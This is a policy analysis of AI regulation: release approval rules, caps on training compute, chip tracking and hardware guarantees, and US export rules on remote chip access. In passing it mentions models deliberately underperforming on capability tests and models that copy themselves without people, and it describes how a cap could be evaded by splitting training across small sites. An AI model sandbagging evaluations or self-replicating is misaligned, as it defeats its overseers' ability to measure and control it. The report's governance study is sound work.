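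The second rule stops five additional dangerous models using the same tests, so a check doesn't need perfect tests to be useful. It also delays 45 safe models, nine for each additional dangerous one it stops. That trade-off is worthwhile if releasing a dangerous model does more than nine times as much harm as delaying a safe one. This is plausible for a model that might help someone start a pandemic, but not for one that might give poor tax advice. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that nobody knows the real numbers, and that if only one model in 1,000 were dangerous, the delays would be much harder to justify.

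The rule would also give developers a strong commercial reason to pay for clearer tests, because ambiguous results like those of Anthropic's biology tests would delay a launch. Under the first rule, a developer that wants to launch is better off not testing too thoroughly.

Shifting the burden of proof to developers could still fail if the standard of proof is wrong. No developer can prove that a frontier model has no dangerous abilities, so a regulator that insisted on this would have to ban every new model. More likely, it would be pressured to accept whatever evidence companies could produce, and approval would become a formality. A workable standard would probably require developers to show that the protections around a model are strong enough for the abilities it may have. Developers can make this sort of claim in a safety case, and independent experts can challenge it.

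The US government briefly shifted the burden to Anthropic when it imposed export controls on Fable 5. This shows that a government can stop a frontier model within days without a perfect test, but Anthropic had no published standard to meet.

A rule about release would also have done little to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, because it wouldn't have covered OpenAI's research model. MONITOR, the bill that would shift the burden most directly, requires approval at release. SAFE also covers internal use, but Hashim and colleagues note that most of its measures, apart from emergency powers to halt a model, would begin only after 18 months. By comparison, Anthropic's safety policy went from version 3.0 to 3.4 in less than five months in 2026.

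## Can limits on computing power do what safety tools cannot?

Most audits and safety laws apply to models that a company has already trained. A cap on computing power would stop anyone from training a model above a certain size, and a government could enforce it without relying on the developer's tests or promises. In principle, a cap could keep a dangerous capability from existing anywhere, but it depends on rival states accepting inspections and becomes less effective as researchers learn to train equally capable models with fewer chips. The chip rules that the United States adopted in November 2026 also limit access to computing power, but they mainly restrict Chinese companies and do not restrict the most capable developers.

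### Counting operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that chips perform while training a model. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second at a precision common in training. If each chip runs at half that speed in practice, 10,000 H100s running for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) perform 10,000 × (5 × 10^14) × 8.64 million, or about 4 × 10^25 operations. That is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk and below California's threshold for a frontier model.

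More compute lets a developer train a larger network on more data, which generally makes it more capable. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) compared models of different sizes in two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. It measured ability by time horizon, which is how long a person would need to do the tasks a model can complete. Multiplying the compute by a fixed factor multiplied the time horizon by a roughly fixed factor, and the relationship was about the same in both families.

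The paper also uses a simple model of progress to argue that if compute grew half as fast, time horizons would grow half as fast too. This assumes that AI can't set off runaway progress by improving its own software without more chips. The paper concedes that this is disputable, and the assumption looks less safe now that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic.

Compute is a crude measure of danger, because the same number of operations could go into a model for weather or one for hacking. But a regulator can measure it by counting chips before the model exists. This doesn't require drawing out the model's full ability, and the model can't distort the result by deliberately underperforming.

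### Counting chips

Unlike software, which anyone can copy, chips have to be manufactured, shipped, powered and cooled. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how few companies make the frontier chips. Taiwan's TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could therefore follow new chips from a few factories to the data centres that install them.

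Chips already in use are harder to find. Of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Even when the owner is known, the location may not be. Epoch's catalogue of large data centres, which it built from permits, company documents and satellite images, covers only about 15% of the chips.

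### A cap, step by step

The most detailed draft of a compute cap comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to stop the development of superintelligent AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition that would work roughly like this:

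1. Members ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither.
2. Members find existing chips and move every group larger than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored data centres.
3. Inspectors track new chips from the factory so that they go only to those data centres.
4. Inspectors check whether the chips are running existing models, which members allow, or training new ones.
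5. Members ban research that would make general AI more capable or make the cap harder to verify.
6. The coalition uses export controls and sanctions against states that stay outside, and may go further to disrupt a dangerous project.

The ban would start at a hundredth of California's threshold. Training DeepSeek-R1, an open model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so nobody could legally repeat that training run, although people could keep using the model. Other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set their bans at 10^25 or 10^27 operations. The proposals differ so widely because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, which is also why Scher and colleagues chose a low figure.

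Inspectors could check workloads by watching the chips with tamper-proof cameras, measuring power use and network traffic, and rerunning some of the declared work to see whether the results match. If they still can't tell what a chip is doing, they could have it switched off and verify that it stays off. Koopmanschap and Barten think this last resort makes monitoring inside known data centres dependable, but switching chips off would also destroy much of their economic value.

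Each state also has to convince its rivals that it isn't hiding anything, including in military data centres. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But missile silos are much easier to recognise than rooms of computers.

### What could stay hidden

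Large data centres give off a lot of heat. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and typically needs big cooling towers, which look out of proportion to such a small building. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's detection estimates with the time each site would need to reach 10^24 operations, at 5 × 10^14 operations a second per chip.

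| H100s | What is visible from outside | Time to reach the banned level |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Large cooling equipment, usually detectable by satellite | About 2 days |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | About 3 weeks |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | About 8 months |
| 16 | Hardly anything | About 4 years |

A hidden site far too small for satellites to pick out could therefore break the ban within weeks or months. Even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice if a government concealed them. Satellites can't enforce a cap as low as 10^24, so enforcement would depend on purchase records, whistleblowers, spies and honest declarations. A ban at 10^27 would be much easier to police, since 10,000 H100s would need over six years to reach it, but it would permit far more capable models.

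Bans on research are even harder to verify. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that inspectors look for unfamiliar methods in approved training runs as a sign of banned research. This could catch a country that developed a method secretly and then used it in a monitored data centre, but not one that did both in secret.

### Guarantees built into the chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes automating some of the inspectors' work with hardware. Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof case with a "guarantee processor", which would monitor all data and instructions going in and out. It could record how much computing the chip did and sign the record with a secret key. Processors on thousands of chips could combine their records to prove that a model took fewer than a set number of operations, without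 revealing the exact number or the model's design.

Trying to open the case would erase the key and could also blow tiny fuses that ruin the chip. The processor could enforce rules too, for example by refusing to continue a large training run without a licence. It might also require a software update every three months and block the chip if none arrived. If several states had to sign each update, no government could change the rules alone.

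States would still have to trust the design. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that rivals design it together and justify every choice to each other, or that each bloc supply its own guarantee processor, with the device locking if the two processors disagree. Inspectors would also take apart about one finished device in 1,000. If someone slipped in 1,000 compromised devices, the inspectors would have about a 63% chance of catching at least one. This would help against a secret training run, which needs many chips. But a thief who wants to copy a finished model may need only one compromised device, which inspectors would miss 99.9% of the time.

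The chip also can't detect how people will use its output. Searching for software flaws involves the same computation whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them.

Some components exist, such as commercial chips that encrypt data while processing it, but the complete system does not. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gave hardware mechanisms for monitoring and tracking chips its lowest readiness rating, meaning they had no working prototypes. It gave its highest rating to data-centre inspections and the tracking of chip shipments. A year later, Barnett described early prototypes and demonstrations that still had to be made secure against attacks by states. Petrie and colleagues expect development to take several years, so a cap that began soon would have to rely mostly on human inspectors.

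### Costly to train, cheap to run

Training takes a lot of computing because the model has to process an enormous amount of text. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for every token, while running the finished model takes about two. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text therefore takes 6 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^24 operations. Writing a 1,000-token answer takes 2 × 10^11 × 10^3, or 2 × 10^14, so training uses as much computing as writing 30 billion such answers.

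Barnett estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Governments can concentrate on large data centres before a model is trained, but afterwards they would have to watch every small cluster that could run it, or account for every copy.

Accounting for every copy of a model's weights may be impossible. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training also leaves copies on many chips and in many saved checkpoints. Even a developer that deleted every copy would have no known way to prove this to a rival country, and if it had published the weights, it could not realistically recall them.

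Barnett therefore wants restraint to begin before anyone trains a "catastrophically dangerous" model. He includes in this category models that aren't dangerous themselves but could substantially speed up the development of ones that are. His plan lets people keep running existing models because he considers none of them dangerous in this sense. That has become harder to assume since Anthropic announced that it had reached its threshold for accelerated AI research, although it based this on models it expected to build. If such models already exist inside the companies, a training cap would come too late to prevent them, and governments would also have to monitor how the companies run them.

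### A threshold that has to keep falling

Better training methods can let a model trained with less compute than the threshold match earlier models that needed more. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r each year, it falls tenfold in log 10 / log r years, and the threshold has to fall just as fast to keep covering the same abilities. The last column below shows how long it would take for an ability that now requires 10^24 operations, the banned level, to need only 10^22, where Scher and colleagues' monitoring begins.

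| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time for a tenfold fall | Time to slip from the ban to the unmonitored range |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 10 times | 1 year | 2 years |
| 60 times | 6.7 months | 13 months |

Barnett gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year for how fast the compute needed to reach a given capability falls. The lower figure comes from a study of models from 2012 to 2023 and covers only pre-training. The higher one comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which estimated 16 to 60 times for 2023 to 2025 and included post-training. A LessWrong commenter argued that this post overestimated the rate. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds that the compute needed falls severalfold each year, and possibly tenfold or more, but warns that different statistical assumptions could change some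 estimates almost tenfold.

Epoch AI also suggests that most of the gain may come from better training data rather than better algorithms. If so, a research ban would have to cover how companies write and select their data, which is a much more ordinary activity than inventing algorithms.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses the theory that most gains in pre-training came from a few methods whose benefit depends on how much compute the developer uses. If this is true, a cap on compute may be more effective. Methods that help mainly in huge training runs would do less for a small hidden project, and researchers would have trouble discovering them under a cap because they would need to test them at large scale.

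Even at the slowest rate, a fixed threshold becomes much less effective within a few years. Barnett thinks that restraining AI for more than a few months would probably require some limits on research. Scher and colleagues think such limits are feasible because the people who can contribute to frontier research probably number only in the thousands or tens of thousands, few enough for governments to interview. AI systems that do the research themselves would undermine this approach.

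### How governments could lose the option

Faster algorithms are one of 15 developments that Barnett argues could make restraint much harder or impossible. He sorts them into four groups: failure to track or monitor hardware, erosion of the threshold, the creation of dangerous models, and loss of political support. He judges five of the developments almost impossible to reverse: continued algorithmic progress, new and more efficient kinds of AI, the development of a dangerous model, the release of such a model, and the release of a model that can survive and copy itself without people.

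Other changes are difficult but not impossible to reverse. If thousands of small buyers own AI chips, governments can still look for them, but at great expense. If companies and hospitals come to depend on AI, politicians will find restraint harder to defend. Barnett considers some political obstacles reversible, such as a government's refusal to admit inspectors, because leaders may change their minds after a frightening event. By then, though, the chips may have spread or someone may have trained the model.

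Nobody knows exactly where these points of no return are. Barnett therefore wants governments to prepare now by tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated, funding monitoring technology, requiring companies to report capabilities, and talking to rivals. None of this would halt AI development, so even people who doubt they'll ever want a halt would give up fairly little by keeping the option open.

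### Ways around a cap

Developers may be able to spread one training run over many small sites connected by the internet. At the speed assumed above, about 230 H100s could reach 10^24 operations in 100 days. That is only 15 clusters of the largest size Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored, at a cost of under $8 million. Communication between the sites would slow the work, but researchers keep publishing ways to reduce this slowdown. Governments could limit the memory in small clusters, lower the permitted size or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Each of these measures makes the system more intrusive or is open to evasion.

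A model can also become more capable after training if it reasons for longer, and a cap on training doesn't cover the computing power this uses. If dangerous results need a great deal of it, the work would have to happen in large data centres that inspectors already watch. If a small cluster is enough, governments would also have to limit how people run models.

Rivals who don't join could also undermine an agreement to limit computing power. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, it might take a couple of years for somebody else to catch up. Scher and colleagues expect the two powers to bring in most other states through pressure and shared benefits. Barnett accepts that in extreme cases the two powers might need to use military force against a data centre, which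 could start the kind of war that the agreement is partly meant to prevent.

Verification can give each side evidence that the other is holding back, though it can't remove the incentive to race. This evidence matters if the race is a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does.

### Power and lost benefits

A compute cap would give governments new ways to control people. They would monitor data centres, approve research projects and keep track of scientists. The United States and China would initially run the agreement. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, but reply that without a cap, between one and ten people might end up controlling superintelligence. This is a strong reply for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but anyone who doesn't would have to accept definite surveillance to prevent a speculative danger.

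Petrie and colleagues suggest safeguards, such as requiring several major states to approve every rule. Chips that verify claims but don't enforce rules would also give governments less power over the chips' owners. But these safeguards protect states from each other better than they protect citizens from their own governments.

The cap would also delay benefits. Members could keep using existing models and develop specialised ones, such as those for self-driving cars, but would give up better general models that might speed up medicine and science. This loss would grow with time, and Scher and colleagues think the halt may have to last decades. Narayanan and Kapoor object to drastic measures based on unreliable estimates of catastrophe, and their objection applies more strongly to the cap than to any audit or reporting law.

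### The American chip rules of November 2026

The United States already restricts computing power, but for a different purpose. It bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, and Chinese companies have got around this by renting chips in other countries. A rule to close that gap took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre in the world that supplies a significant amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already do this have 90 days to obtain a licence or face future export restrictions.

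The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the bureau considers likely routes for diverting chips. Companies headquartered in the United States do not need these licences if they meet reporting requirements.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. At 16 bits, the limit equals about 750 H100s. Running at half speed for a year, they would perform about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, 12 times the level that Scher and colleagues would ban. So the rule would hinder the largest Chinese training runs, but a data centre could provide the computing power for a smaller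 one without triggering it.

Enforcement has been slow. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, and in November 2026 officials were still arguing in public about why the department had been late to restrict the company's supply. A Senate bill would have the department track AI chips, which is also Barnett's first recommendation.

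American policy has also worked against limits on computing power. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* points out that a policy of selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China increases China's ability to develop frontier models. Barnett recommends offering smaller buyers remote access instead of chips, because this keeps the hardware in a few large data centres. By restricting remote access, the November rule may give Chinese companies more reason to smuggle chips or make their own, which would make a later cap harder to verify.

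The rule shows that a government can limit computing power without a company's consent and without testing any models. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can still train models of any size. If the rule slows their Chinese competitors, their lead will grow, and the rule doesn't require them to use that lead to work on safety.
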